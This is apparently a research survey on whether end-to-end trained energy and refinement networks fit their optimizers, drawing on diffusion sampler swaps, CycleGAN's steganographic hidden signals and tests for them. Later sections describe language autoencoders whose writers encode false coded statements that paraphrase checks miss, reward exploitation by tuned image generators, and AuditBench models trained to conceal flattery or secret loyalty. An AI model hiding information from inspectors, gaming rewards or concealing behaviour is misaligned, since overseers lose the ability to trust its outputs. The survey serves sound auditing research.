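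Du and colleagues trained IREM with a replay buffer, as Energy-Based Transformers later did, to guard against worse answers on longer runs. On a shortest-path distance task, the buffer reduced the squared error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. IREM runs each prediction until the energy stops changing, so this improvement suggests that the buffer moved the energy minima closer to the right answers. Passing the gradient through only the last step gave an error of 0.0274 and cut memory use to about a third.

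IRED learns ten energy landscapes for each problem, one for each noise level, and the landscapes are smoother at higher noise. To make a prediction, IRED starts from random noise, takes several descent steps on the smoothest landscape, then rescales the result and continues on the next landscape. It rejects any step that would raise the energy.

The table compares the two systems on problems like those in training and on harder ones. The harder Sudokus had 17 to 34 digits filled in, compared with 31 to 42 in training, and the harder graphs had more nodes. Results for the matrix tasks are squared errors, so lower is better.

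| Task | IREM, familiar | IRED, familiar | IREM, harder | IRED, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix addition (error) | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| Matrix completion (error) | 0.0183 | 0.0174 | 0.2074 | 0.2054 |
| Matrix inverse (error) | 0.0108 | 0.0095 | 0.2083 | 0.2063 |
| Sudoku (solved) | 93.5% | 99.4% | 24.6% | 62.1% |
| Graph connectivity (accuracy) | 94.3% | 99.1% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
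| First move on a shortest path (correct) | 90.4% | 92.6% | 88.4% | 91.9% |

IRED did better than IREM throughout, but the gap was large only on the harder Sudokus. Du and colleagues reported in 2022 that IREM performs poorly when answers have discrete values, so the gap may have little to do with steering.

The budget tests don't distinguish the systems either. IREM's error kept falling when it ran for more than its five training steps. IRED's error on harder matrix inverses fell about 2%, from 0.2110 with 10 steps to 0.2063 with 40. Without its second loss term, IRED solved 45.1% of harder Sudokus with one step per landscape and 59.7% with several. Neither system drifted away from right answers, as it would with a shaped landscape.

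One of IRED's ablations is effectively an optimizer swap. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum compared gradient descent with the noisy update that diffusion models use, again without the second loss term. Neither procedure is used in denoising training, so both could run on the same learned landscapes. On harder Sudokus, gradient descent solved 45.1% and the noisy update 35.0%. On familiar shortest-path problems, the two differed by 0.1 points. A swap can therefore lower the solve rate on difficult problems by about ten points even when the network could not have adapted to either optimizer.

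### Where the wrong answers come from

Denoising shapes the slope around right answers, but a wrong answer elsewhere could still have a lower energy. IRED's second loss term, the contrastive term, addresses this directly:

loss = −ln( exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻)) )

E⁺ is the energy of the right answer and E⁻ is the energy of a wrong one, with the same noise added to both answers. The loss is 0.69 if the energies are equal and 0.05 if the wrong answer's energy is higher by 3.

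The wrong answers used in training usually come from corrupting the right one, without using the optimizer. On the three matrix tasks, however, the researchers also ran two steps of gradient descent on the current energy, starting from the corrupted answer. Training there raises the energy of places the optimizer reaches, so the optimizer can again influence the energy landscape. Blocking the gradient through those two steps doesn't rule out this influence, since the image generators trained with short Langevin chains adapted to their samplers without any such gradient.

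The risk is probably smaller in IRED because its two-step runs start near right answers and the denoising term separately constrains the slopes. In the bowl, if the minimum is already at the right answer, the wrong answers scatter evenly around it and don't shift it in either direction. IRED's largest gain also came on Sudoku, where the wrong answers were just corrupted right answers.

Removing the contrastive term lowered IRED's score on harder Sudokus from 62.1% to 59.7%, which was still far above IREM's score. On harder shortest-path problems, it lowered the score from 91.9% to 87.9%, slightly below IREM's 88.4%. Even with the term, IRED sometimes gave an invalid Sudoku grid a lower energy than the correct one.

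Several other differences prevent this from being a controlled comparison:

| | IREM | IRED |
|---|---|---|
| Main training signal | Error of the last draft | Slope at a corrupted right answer |
| Starting points in training | Noise or stored drafts | Right answers with noise added |
| Gradient through the optimizer | Last step only | None |
| Landscapes per problem | One | Ten |
| Extra loss term | None | Contrastive |
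| Test-time step control | Step size tuned so that the energy falls | Steps that raise the energy rejected |

IREM isn't trained purely end to end, and its replay buffer works against shaping. The results suggest that denoising produces landscapes that work well on harder problems, but they don't show that IREM's landscapes were shaped.

### Descent steps with a loss after each one

A training method can also run the optimizer but evaluate each step separately. *Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) does this for a simulated robot arm, using a network that assigns an energy to a whole future movement. Training corrupts a real movement, takes two descent steps with a stop-gradient between them, and compares the result with the real movement after each step.

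In the bowl, a single step can reach y\* from every corrupted draft only if γa = 1 and m = y\*. This kind of training therefore matches the steepness to the step size but still puts the minimum at y\*. If the step size were halved at test time, the first step would move the draft halfway to y\*, and further steps would close the gap.

Vélez García and colleagues consider it an advantage that training matches use. Trained on a narrow set of expert demonstrations, their system succeeded in 95% of trials, against 68% for the best earlier method. They also used two refinement steps at test time, so this success rate doesn't show where more steps would lead. Each step also passes through a small learned network that keeps the draft realistic. Training without that network cut success from 98% to 50% on another dataset, so replacing only gradient descent would test just part of the update.

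### Diffusion models under other samplers

Dai and Du describe an energy-based model by three choices: the energy, the procedure that searches or samples it, and the learning method. They suggest developing new methods by changing one choice and keeping the other two. This approach has succeeded with the image generators called diffusion models, where researchers routinely change the sampler after training.

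A diffusion model learns by denoising, with the noise level as an extra input. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current draft x(t), which also gives an estimate x̂ of the clean image:

x̂ = (x(t) − σ(t)·ε̂) / α(t)

next draft = α(next)·x̂ + σ(next)·ε̂

Here α and σ are the amounts of image and noise at each level. The next level can be slightly cleaner or much cleaner, because the training loss doesn't specify which level should follow. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a sampler introduced in 2020, uses this update. With it, an already trained diffusion model could produce good images in far fewer steps, without the fresh noise that the original sampler added at every step.

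A perfect noise estimate would recover the image in a single step if only one image were possible, but when many are possible, x̂ is an average of them at high noise levels, so large steps lose detail. A fair test therefore checks whether the results converge as the steps get smaller, as with neural ODEs. If the sampler adds noise, only the distribution of images has to converge.

Recent results mostly follow this pattern. *ADT* (2025) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, with 30, 50, 100 and 200 DDIM steps. Quality levelled off at about 100 steps for both an ordinarily fine-tuned version and one tuned on the sampler's output.

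The choice of sampler can still greatly affect the results of a locally trained network. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to output the velocity from a noise image to a real one. A sampler must follow that velocity for one unit of time, so 250 equal steps must each have size 0.004. In *Equilibrium Matching*, Wang and Du (2025) changed the step size but kept 250 steps, and even small changes sharply reduced image quality. The network had not learned to steer the sampler, because flow matching never runs the sampler during training. With a step size of 0.003, the sampler covers only three quarters of the required time. A fair comparison would also have changed the number of steps to keep the total time at one.

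### Equilibrium Matching under other optimizers

Equilibrium Matching removes the fixed running time. For a blend of a real image x and noise ε, its training target is

(ε − x)·c(g)

where g is the fraction of the real image in the blend. In the main version, c stays at 4 until g reaches 0.8, then falls steadily to zero at the clean image. The network doesn't receive the noise level.

On ImageNet, Equilibrium Matching scored better than flow matching at every step size tested. Wang and Du also changed the optimizer and the number of steps. The table gives FID scores (lower is better). The rows come from several evaluations, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

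| Change from 250 steps of gradient descent | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum, largest model | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Nesterov momentum, smaller model | 32.85 | 32.97 |
| Adam without momentum, smaller model | 32.85 | 36.35 |
| Langevin sampling with decreasing noise, smaller model | 20.42 | 21.11 |
| Stop when the slope is small, 657 steps on average | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| Stop when the slope is small, 141 steps on average | 36.4 | 39.6 |

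Momentum made almost no difference to these scores, and a run more than twice as long gave slightly better images. Adam did worse, but the form Wang and Du used moves each pixel by the same amount however small its slope is, so it can't settle smoothly even in a perfect landscape. They also report a score of 1.93 for both gradient descent and Euler's method on the largest model, but this adds no evidence because the two updates are identical at their step size.

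Another experiment serves as a restart test. Starting from validation images with various amounts of noise, Equilibrium Matching nearly matched a flow model that received the correct noise level. From images with no noise, Equilibrium Matching scored 6.2 and the flow model scored 5.4. A flow model without the noise level scored 138.1, which again reflects the missing input rather than steering. Equilibrium Matching's result comes partly from its training target, which is zero at clean images, but the images in this test were not in the training set.

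The long-run result also needs qualifying, because perfect descent could end by copying the training set. Wang and Du show that, for an ideal network with a finite training set, the training images are resting points. They also attract nearby drafts when c decreases steadily. The generated images differed from their nearest training images, so the real network had learned something smoother. Reaching a minimum is therefore not enough for an image generator to pass the test, and a long run should also preserve variety.

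The optimizer influenced training only through the shape of c, which Wang and Du chose by comparing image quality after gradient descent, retuning the step size for each candidate. That choice may favour gradient descent, although no training signal from the optimizer reached the network's weights. Without a matching network trained end-to-end for comparison, the good results under new optimizers can't be credited to local training alone.

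### Fine-tuning through the whole sampler

Some researchers fine-tune a diffusion model through its sampler after its initial training, which restores the conditions for steering. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, DRaFT. It generates an image with 50 DDIM steps, scores the finished image with a reward network, and passes the gradient back through the steps. The reward might predict which images people prefer. AlignProp uses the same approach, as the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains.

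DRaFT can also place a stop-gradient before the last K steps. On a human-preference score where the original model had 0.270, the tuned models scored as follows:

| Steps that pass a gradient | Preference score |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

Full backpropagation did worst because its gradients grew very large and made training difficult. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well each landscape would work with another sampler.

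Even with the stop-gradient, training through only the last step also changed what the network did at earlier steps, because the same network runs at every noise level. Clark and colleagues tested this by using the original weights for the first part of a run and the tuned weights for the rest. Even when the network had been tuned through only the last step, the tuned weights had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

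Later work found this less reliable. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports that the one-step version of AlignProp became unstable as tuning continued and did not generalize well to earlier steps. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also warns that training only the last few steps may not be enough, although training earlier ones is resource-intensive and can make gradients explode.

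Diffusion models usually need guidance, a sampler setting, to produce their best images. But when Clark and colleagues tuned a model with ReFL, a method related to DRaFT, it did about as well without guidance during training as with it. They suggest that the network may have learned to make up for the missing guidance. They also found that DRaFT gave similar results with DDIM and with a sampler that adds noise at each step. However, they appear to have compared separate training runs, which would not show whether a network tuned with one sampler works with the other.

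*ADT* comes closest to that test. It runs a sampler during tuning and trains the model adversarially, with a second network judging the results. The researchers then ran the tuned models with samplers they had not used in training. Using the same sampler in training and testing gave the best score on several measures. For example, the model tuned with DDIM had its best FID with DDIM. But the test sampler seemed to affect image quality more than the training sampler did. The results suggest a mild fit to the training sampler, not the collapse seen in one-dimensional regression.

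*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from tuning SANA-Sprint, a generator designed for very few steps, directly on a reward. The table shows its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for.

| Sampling steps | Original | Tuned on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Extra steps helped the original model but harmed the tuned one, as they would if tuning had fitted the network to a very short run. However, the tuned model's images also contained artefacts that raised the reward without improving the picture, and each extra step may have added more of them. Measuring the reward at each step count would help distinguish these explanations, because the reward should fall on longer runs if the network was fitted to a short one, but could stay high if the network learned to exploit the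 reward.

*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measures rewards at one, two, four and eight steps, and its method beat the alternatives at every step count. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a gradient through the sampler. *Diff-Aid* (2026) tests directly for overfitting to a sampler. It trained an add-on for the image generator FLUX.1-Dev with a 28-step sampler, and the add-on still improved the images at six step counts from 4 to 50. It also improved a separate version of the generator built for four steps.

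None of these experiments tests two copies of the same diffusion model, one tuned through all the steps and one through only the last, with a new sampler. It therefore remains open whether training through the whole sampler makes a diffusion model less tolerant of other samplers.

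## Hidden signals in an intermediate image

CycleGAN, a 2017 image translator, is the clearest example of what probing an intermediate draft can reveal, because its intermediate output is a picture anyone can inspect.

### From photo to map and back

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photo x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photo. Two other networks learn to tell real images from generated ones, which pushes F and G toward realistic output.

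Realism alone would let F output any plausible map, so a second loss compares each image with the result of its round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The loss is zero only if G can recover every photo exactly from the map F makes of it, and F can recover every map exactly from the photo G makes of it. The hope was that F would draw roads and buildings correctly because G needs them to reconstruct the photo. But a correct street map omits details that G has to restore, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photos share the same correct map.

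The gradient passes back through G into F, so training adjusts the map to improve the rebuilt photo, much as end-to-end training adjusts an early draft to improve the last one. Chu and colleagues saw the effect in a photo of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the map, but G restored the dots precisely. When they amplified the map's local contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty.

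A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values, so a texture that raises each one by either zero or one brightness level could store about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photo.

Chu and colleagues added random noise to the map to find out where the information was, and measured how much the rebuilt photo changed, averaging over 50 photos. The damage was near its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels did little harm, so most of the information about the photo was in faint, fine variation and not in the visible map.

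They also made two separate edits to a photo of a grass field, each adding a tree in a different place. Each edit slightly changed the map generated from the photo, and adding both changes to the original map made G draw both trees. Adding one of the changes to another photo's map did not reliably produce a tree, so the signal depended on the surrounding map.

Finally, they used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of an arbitrary map until G output an unrelated photo of their choice. The altered map looked the same as the original. They describe the change as low-amplitude without giving a number, but report that the change needed became smaller as CycleGAN trained. During training, G became more responsive to faint signals while F learned to produce them.

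### Measuring the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, turned these observations into two scores. Sensitivity to noise is the mean squared change in the rebuilt image, added up over noise levels from 0 to 0.2, where 0.08 is about 10 brightness levels. Reconstruction honesty uses rounding. A real map contains only a few colours, so they replaced every pixel with the nearest colour from that palette and computed

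(error of the photo rebuilt from the rounded map) − (error of the photo rebuilt from the original map)

Rounding leaves the visible map almost unchanged but removes faint variation, so a large difference suggests a hidden signal. Lower is better for both scores.

They tested CycleGAN and two related translators, UNIT and MUNIT, which turned aerial photos and video game frames into maps with one colour per type of object. They also tried two defences. One added faint noise to the map during training before G received it. The other, a guess loss, trained an extra network to tell each photo from its reconstruction.

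| Network | Rounding, game | Noise, game | Rounding, aerial | Noise, aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| CycleGAN, trained with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| CycleGAN, guess loss | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with a round-trip loss | 2.5 | 245 | 21.4 | 687 |

Training with noise cut CycleGAN's sensitivity by 79% and its rounding score by 67% on the game frames, and by 12% and 44% on the aerial photos. The rounding results are stronger evidence that the hidden signal shrank, because the sensitivity test uses the same kind of noise as the training. The maps became slightly more accurate on both datasets, so the hidden signal had not been helping F to produce them.

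UNIT's results show why one score is not enough. On the game frames, UNIT was almost as sensitive to noise as CycleGAN, but rounding did little damage. It was also very sensitive to noise in the opposite direction, from map to photo and back to map, where nothing needs to be hidden because a photo can show everything in the map. A network can therefore be sensitive to noise without hiding information. A low rounding score doesn't prove that the map has no hidden signal either, because rounding can do little further damage to a reconstruction that was already poor.

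Bashkirova and colleagues also translated videos of one animated actor into another, a task in which no information has to be lost. CycleGAN's sensitivity to noise was 6.5, compared with 1.1 after training with noise. They took this as a sign of a hidden signal even here, although the evidence is weaker because it comes only from the noise test.

Later designs removed the signal or moved it out of the image. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added a filter inside the loop to remove fine detail, which improved the later segmentation of cell nuclei. *StegoGAN* (2024) added noise to the image and passed the extra information through a separate channel between the networks' internal features.

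### The same loop with text in the middle

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar loop built around a language model. A writer network turns one of the model's internal states, a long list of numbers, into a few short paragraphs. A reader network turns the paragraphs back into a list of numbers. Training scores the pair by how closely the two lists match.

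The writer is trained by reinforcement learning, with the quality of the reader's reconstruction as its reward, and no gradient passes to it from the reader. When early experiments skipped the initial training on readable summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction improved. As with the image generators trained on short chains, blocking the gradient didn't prevent this, because the writer's reward still depended on the reader's result.

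The finished systems did better, as the reconstruction got only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. They concluded there was little evidence of a code.

However, paraphrasing can miss a code that lies in what the text asserts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes small systems in which every true fact about the input was known. In all five standard training runs, the writer produced false statements that the reader relied on, as if "red" had come to stand for something else. A faithful paraphrase would keep such statements.

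Dingeto exposed the code by replacing the reader with a separately trained one. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. If the new reader had simply been worse, the true statements would have lost their effect too.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the text is accurate. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a replication on the open model Qwen2.5-7B in which one pair began training on deliberately false descriptions. After training, it recovered 68% of the variation in the model's internal states, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstruction may have been good partly because the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly.

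Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an internal state from text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify that state. Similarly, a correct answer from a refinement network shows that its drafts contained the information the later steps needed, but not that the drafts were getting better as answers.

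### Disturbing a draft halfway through a run

CycleGAN has no fixed optimizer. F and G each run once, and no hand-written rule moves the map toward a lower energy. Its hidden signal therefore results from joint training and is not an example of steering. The method used to find the signal still applies to refinement networks, because they also pass a draft from one trained computation to the next.

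A small energy shows what a code in a draft could look like. Suppose the draft contains two numbers, u and v. The answer is u, and the training loss ignores v. Both start at 0, the right answer is u = 1, and the optimizer takes two steps of gradient descent on

E(u, v) = −(100uv + 0.01v)/γ

The network has computed the right answer, 1, from the input, and the 0.01 is one hundredth of it. Each step adds 100v to u and 100u + 0.01 to v. The first step leaves u at 0 and sets v to 0.01, and the second raises u to 1. The training error is then zero, but after the first step the answer is present only as a faint detail, the small value of v. The energy falls at both steps, so tracking it would not reveal this encoding.

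The comparison case is a bowl with its minimum at u = 1 and v = 0, steep enough that each step covers 90% of the remaining distance. The table shows u after the second step when a tester changes the draft between the first and second steps.

| Change after the first step | Bowl | Coded landscape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Add 0.01 to u | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Add 0.01 to v | 0.99 | 2.00 |
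| Round both numbers to one decimal place | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Keep u but replace v with 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the bowl, optimization recovers because the slopes lead to the same minimum from any nearby draft. In the coded landscape, v is the only information available to the second step.

A disturbed run may need extra steps to recover. In the gentler bowl with γ = 0.1 and a = 1, noise added after step five of ten still has 59% of its original size at step ten, and 7% after twenty more steps. The fair comparison is with an undisturbed run of the same length, because comparing the disturbed run with the right answer would confuse a hidden code with a misplaced minimum like the shaped bowl's.

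Rounding works best when the format has a fixed set of legitimate values, as a street map does. A Sudoku draft might give a cell a 60% chance of being 4 and a 40% chance of being 7. Rounding that to a definite 4 discards legitimate uncertainty, so even a network that hides no signal might fail to recover. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would be a fairer test for a signal hidden in small differences between them.

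If a test replaces the draft with one from the same step of another run with the same network and input, it only continues that run and succeeds whenever that run would have. A better replacement is a correct answer corrupted until its error matches the original draft's, or a draft of equal quality from a separately trained network. Restarting from another input's end state, as in the tests of recurrent networks, changes the draft's quality as well as its details. Matching the quality makes it easier to attribute a failure to those details.

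### Fragile drafts without a code

A network with a sharp energy landscape can also fail these tests when the draft contains no hidden signal. Suppose the energy has minima at −1 and 1, with a ridge at 0 between them. A draft at 0.005 descends to 1, but adding noise of −0.01 sends it to −1. If only 1 is correct, the noise makes the answer wrong. Real networks can have such competing minima, as Ren and Liu found when HRM settled near wrong Sudoku grids. If both minima are correct answers, the tester should check whether the new answer is valid, not whether it matches the old one.

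Adding noise can also take a draft outside the network's training range. A diffusion model receives the noise level as an input, so adding noise to a late draft makes that input wrong. A fair test would raise that input to match the added noise and repeat the steps from there.

How damage grows with added noise helps distinguish a hidden code from ordinary fragility. If ridges cause the damage, doubling a small amount of noise roughly doubles the number of drafts close enough to a ridge to cross it, so the average damage rises in proportion. If the image contains a faint code, noise just strong enough to mask it does nearly all the damage, and more noise adds little. CycleGAN's reconstruction error on the game frames followed the second pattern, rising steeply and then levelling off.

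Dingeto replaced the reader, which suggests a more direct check. A tester could pass one network's drafts to a second network, trained separately on the same task, and compare the results with those the second network gets from its own drafts of equal error. If the first network's drafts work well only in the first network, they probably contain a private code. The test requires a shared format, such as an image or a grid of probabilities, so it can't be used on the hidden states of two recurrent networks, which are not interchangeable.

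Recurrent reasoners carry some private information by design. TRM keeps a working state alongside its current answer, and erasing that state could ruin a run simply by removing intermediate work the network needs. If a tester disturbed only the answer, the network might restore it from the working state, so a recovery would not show that the answer alone was enough to continue from.

Training with noise makes a faint code less useful, and both Energy-Based Transformers and Energy-Based Reasoners add noise during descent. A network trained this way could still use a stronger code, or one that repeats the same information in many places. CycleGAN's rounding scores remained well above zero after training with noise, which is a reason to test these networks with rounding or replacement too.

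## What a passed or failed test shows, and how to run a matched comparison

To show that end-to-end training made a network fit its optimizer, an experiment needs to run the same tests on a locally trained counterpart. Few experiments so far have done this.

| Case | Training rule | Tests | Result | Local and end-to-end on equal terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional regression, *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* | End-to-end, ten steps | Budget, stationarity | Gradient descent failed both | No, only the optimizer differed |
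| Image generators, Nijkamp and colleagues | Short chains, no gradient through them | Long run | Garish images | No |
| Boltzmann machines, Decelle and colleagues | Short chains, no gradient through them | Budget | Best at the training length | No |
| Neural ODEs, Ott and colleagues | End-to-end through a solver | Solver swap | Failed only after training with large steps | No |
| Unrolled MRI networks, *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* | End-to-end, fixed depth | Budget | Worse beyond the training depth | No, compared with equilibrium training |
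| GLEAM, Ozturkler and colleagues | Both | Shorter runs | Only the local network improved at every step | Yes, but no swap or longer run |
| Image regularizers, Hertrich and colleagues | Both | None of the six | No result on steering | Yes, but no swap |
| Maze networks, Anil and colleagues | End-to-end | Restart, budget, solver swap | Some passed, one fell to 0% | No |
| HRM, Ren and Liu | Local between segments | Restart, long run | Some runs settled on wrong grids | No |
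| Energy-Based Transformers, Gladstone and colleagues | End-to-end, two or three steps | Budget | Longer runs helped if training varied the steps | No, the local variant differed in other ways |
| *Energy-Based Reasoners* | Gradient through the last seven steps | Budget, stationarity | 99.41% on a long run | No |
| IREM and IRED | Last draft, or denoising | Budget | Neither drifted away | No, many differences |
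| Equilibrium Matching, Wang and Du | Local | Swap, budget, restart | Mostly passed | No |
| CycleGAN, Chu and colleagues | Two networks trained jointly | Noise in the intermediate image | Reconstruction failed | No, and it has no optimizer |

Only GLEAM and the image regularizers come close to equal terms, and neither experiment changed the optimizer.

In the GLEAM experiment, Ozturkler and colleagues trained the same eight-step network once with local training and once with end-to-end training, on knee scans taken at 16 times normal speed. The final images were almost equally good, at 39.65 dB and 39.59 dB respectively. The researchers then examined the images each network produced when stopped after each of the eight steps. The local network's images improved at each step, while the end-to-end network's intermediate images were noisy and were worst after five steps.

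The end-to-end network was apparently passing along drafts that were useful to its later steps but poor as images. If the drafts had only been approaching the answer slowly, they would have improved steadily, as the drafts in the shaped bowl do up to step ten. This result doesn't show that the network would fail with another optimizer. Local training also had an advantage in this test, because it trained every step's output to be a finished image.

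### Sound networks that fail

A network can fail a test because the new optimizer takes too few steps, as happened with the local bowl. Running the optimizer until the draft stops moving removes this problem. Training several networks with different numbers of steps also helps. If the best number of test steps tracks the number used in training, a general shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the failure.

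Larger steps can make the descent unstable. For example, suppose a sound energy over two numbers has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 15 in the other. A step size of 0.1 multiplies the errors by 0.9 and −0.5, so both shrink. A step size of 0.2 multiplies them by 0.8 and −2, so the first error still shrinks, but after ten steps the second is 1,024 times its original size and the whole answer is ruined. This instability can be detected because the energy rises, whereas in the shaped bowl the energy keeps falling as the answer gets worse.

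The new optimizer may also just be worse at the task. IRED's solve rate on harder Sudokus fell by about ten points under a different update, even though its denoising loss used neither update during training.

Finally, a new optimizer may reach drafts unlike any in training. Amos and Yarats ran into this with simulated walking robots in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*. They had been searching over full action sequences, using a learned model to predict each sequence's reward. They then trained a decoder on recorded data so they could search a much smaller space. When they ran the new controller on the simulated robots, it soon reached unfamiliar situations and lost control. They suspected that the controller had found cases where the model's predicted reward was too high. The model had learned from recorded data, without gradients from the new search, so steering is a poor explanation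 for the failure. To address the problem, they kept collecting experience and updating the model while they trained the decoder.

A locally trained counterpart helps identify all of these false alarms. If the new optimizer is unstable or weak, the local network should perform worse too. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks may have different curvatures or be reliable in different regions, so each needs its own step size and its own check that the descent has settled.

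### Fitted networks that pass

A landscape can be fitted to a whole family of optimizers. The shaped bowl works with ten steps of size 0.1, but it also works with many other settings for which the step size times the number of steps is 1:

| Step size | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.03y\* |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00y\* |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.98y\* |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.97y\* |

A tester who halves the step size and doubles the number of steps would see almost no change and miss the misplaced minimum, even though the comparison seems fair.

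The fault can also lie outside the region that descent explores. Take the energy

E(y) = y⁴/4 + 0.4y³ − 0.9y² − 0.4y

and suppose that the right answer is 1. There is a valley at 1, but a deeper one at −2, where the energy is −2.00 instead of −0.65. The ridge between them is at −0.2. Gradient descent from 0 ends at 1 with any small step size, stays there on longer runs and has zero slope when it stops. The network therefore passes the budget test, the stationarity check and many optimizer swaps, although its output isn't the lowest-energy answer. Restarting from −1 exposes the other valley. Newton's method from 0 gives the wrong answer for a different reason: it looks for any point with zero slope, and here it finds the top of the ridge.

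Training with varied optimizers can make a network pass the test even when the stated rule is false, so a swap should use settings outside the range used in training.

### When the network has already chosen the answer

Some energies pass because there is nothing left for the optimizer to do. Let f be an ordinary one-pass network and define

E(y) = (y − f(x))²

The energy's slope is 2(y − f(x)), so a step of size 0.5 takes any draft straight to f(x), as does a step of Newton's method. Further steps leave the answer in place, restarts reach the same answer, and the slope at the output is zero. This energy therefore passes the swap, budget, restart and stationarity tests, and its output is right whenever f(x) is.

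The stated rule is also true, but it explains almost nothing. The function f determines where the minimum is, so the computation that selects the answer happens entirely inside f.

That work could even include a shaped landscape. Suppose f runs ten steps of gradient descent on the shaped bowl and returns the tenth draft, y\*. The outer energy has its minimum at y\* and passes every test, even though the inner computation depends on stopping after exactly ten steps. A matched comparison at the outer level would show no difference between this network and one whose f had learned to produce y\* directly.

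These tests therefore detect a fit between a network and the particular optimizer that runs on it. They don't detect every computation inside the network or show whether it contains an inner optimizer. To study f, researchers would need to look inside it or test it as a one-pass network.

Subtracting half the energy's slope from any draft gives the final answer, f(x), in a single evaluation. In a larger network, a tester could compare the answer's accuracy after one well-chosen step from a random draft with its accuracy after a full run. If the two are close, the refinement steps contribute little, and passing the tests is weak evidence of how the network solved the problem.

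If the descent stops early, end-to-end training can still put f(x) in the wrong place, as it did with the minimum of the two-parameter bowl. The tests would then detect the error.

### A misfit is not a goal

If a fair swap causes a failure only in networks trained end to end, it shows that training has fitted the network to its optimizer's particular behavior, including its errors. The multiply-by-e network was fitted this way through a single number, which cannot represent a goal.

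Good evidence that a system pursues an outcome is that it still reaches the outcome when the usual route changes. A network that fails an optimizer swap doesn't do this, because its landscape stays the same and the new optimizer ends up somewhere else. A network that could bring very different optimizers to the same answer would pass. Failing the swap is therefore weak evidence that a network has a goal, and a network that passes may still have one.

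### Four versions of one network

A controlled experiment would train one architecture in four ways, using the same data and random seeds. A seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the four versions from each seed form a matched set.

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Each step has its own target, with a stop-gradient between steps | Shows how much a swap hurts without credit passing between steps |
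| End-to-end | Loss on the draft after T steps, with gradients through all of them | The version under suspicion |
| End-to-end, random steps | As above, but T varies between training batches | Tests a proposed remedy |
| Planted | The T-step draft is right, but the minimum is deliberately elsewhere | Shows whether the tests can find a known fault |

The regression task x·sin(x) is a sensible first choice because researchers can plot the energy and check the test results against the plot. A second experiment could use Sudoku, where each puzzle has one solution, so a valid answer can't be scored as wrong.

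The local and end-to-end versions differ both in where the gradient passes and in how often the loss applies, so if the local version does better, the stop-gradient may not be the reason. In the bowl, a loss after every step can reach zero only if the first step lands on y\*, which puts the minimum in the right place even when gradients pass through the whole run. A fifth version, with a loss after every step but no stop-gradient, would separate the two effects.

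Each version's learning rate should be tuned with the same number of trials. Ott and colleagues used settings that worked reasonably well across all their solver step sizes, and they caution that this could account for small trends in accuracy. They also averaged only the successful training runs, though they published the failures in a supplement. The main result of a matched comparison should include every seed, because leaving out failures makes a training method that fails more often look more robust than it is.

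### Planting a misplaced minimum

A negative result may mean that the network hasn't learned to steer its optimizer, or that the test is too weak to detect steering. Researchers who audit language models for hidden behaviour have the same problem, and address it by building models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and tried to name its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The researchers could calculate these rates only because they knew each model's hidden behaviour. Several of their methods come from auditing work by Marks and colleagues (2025).

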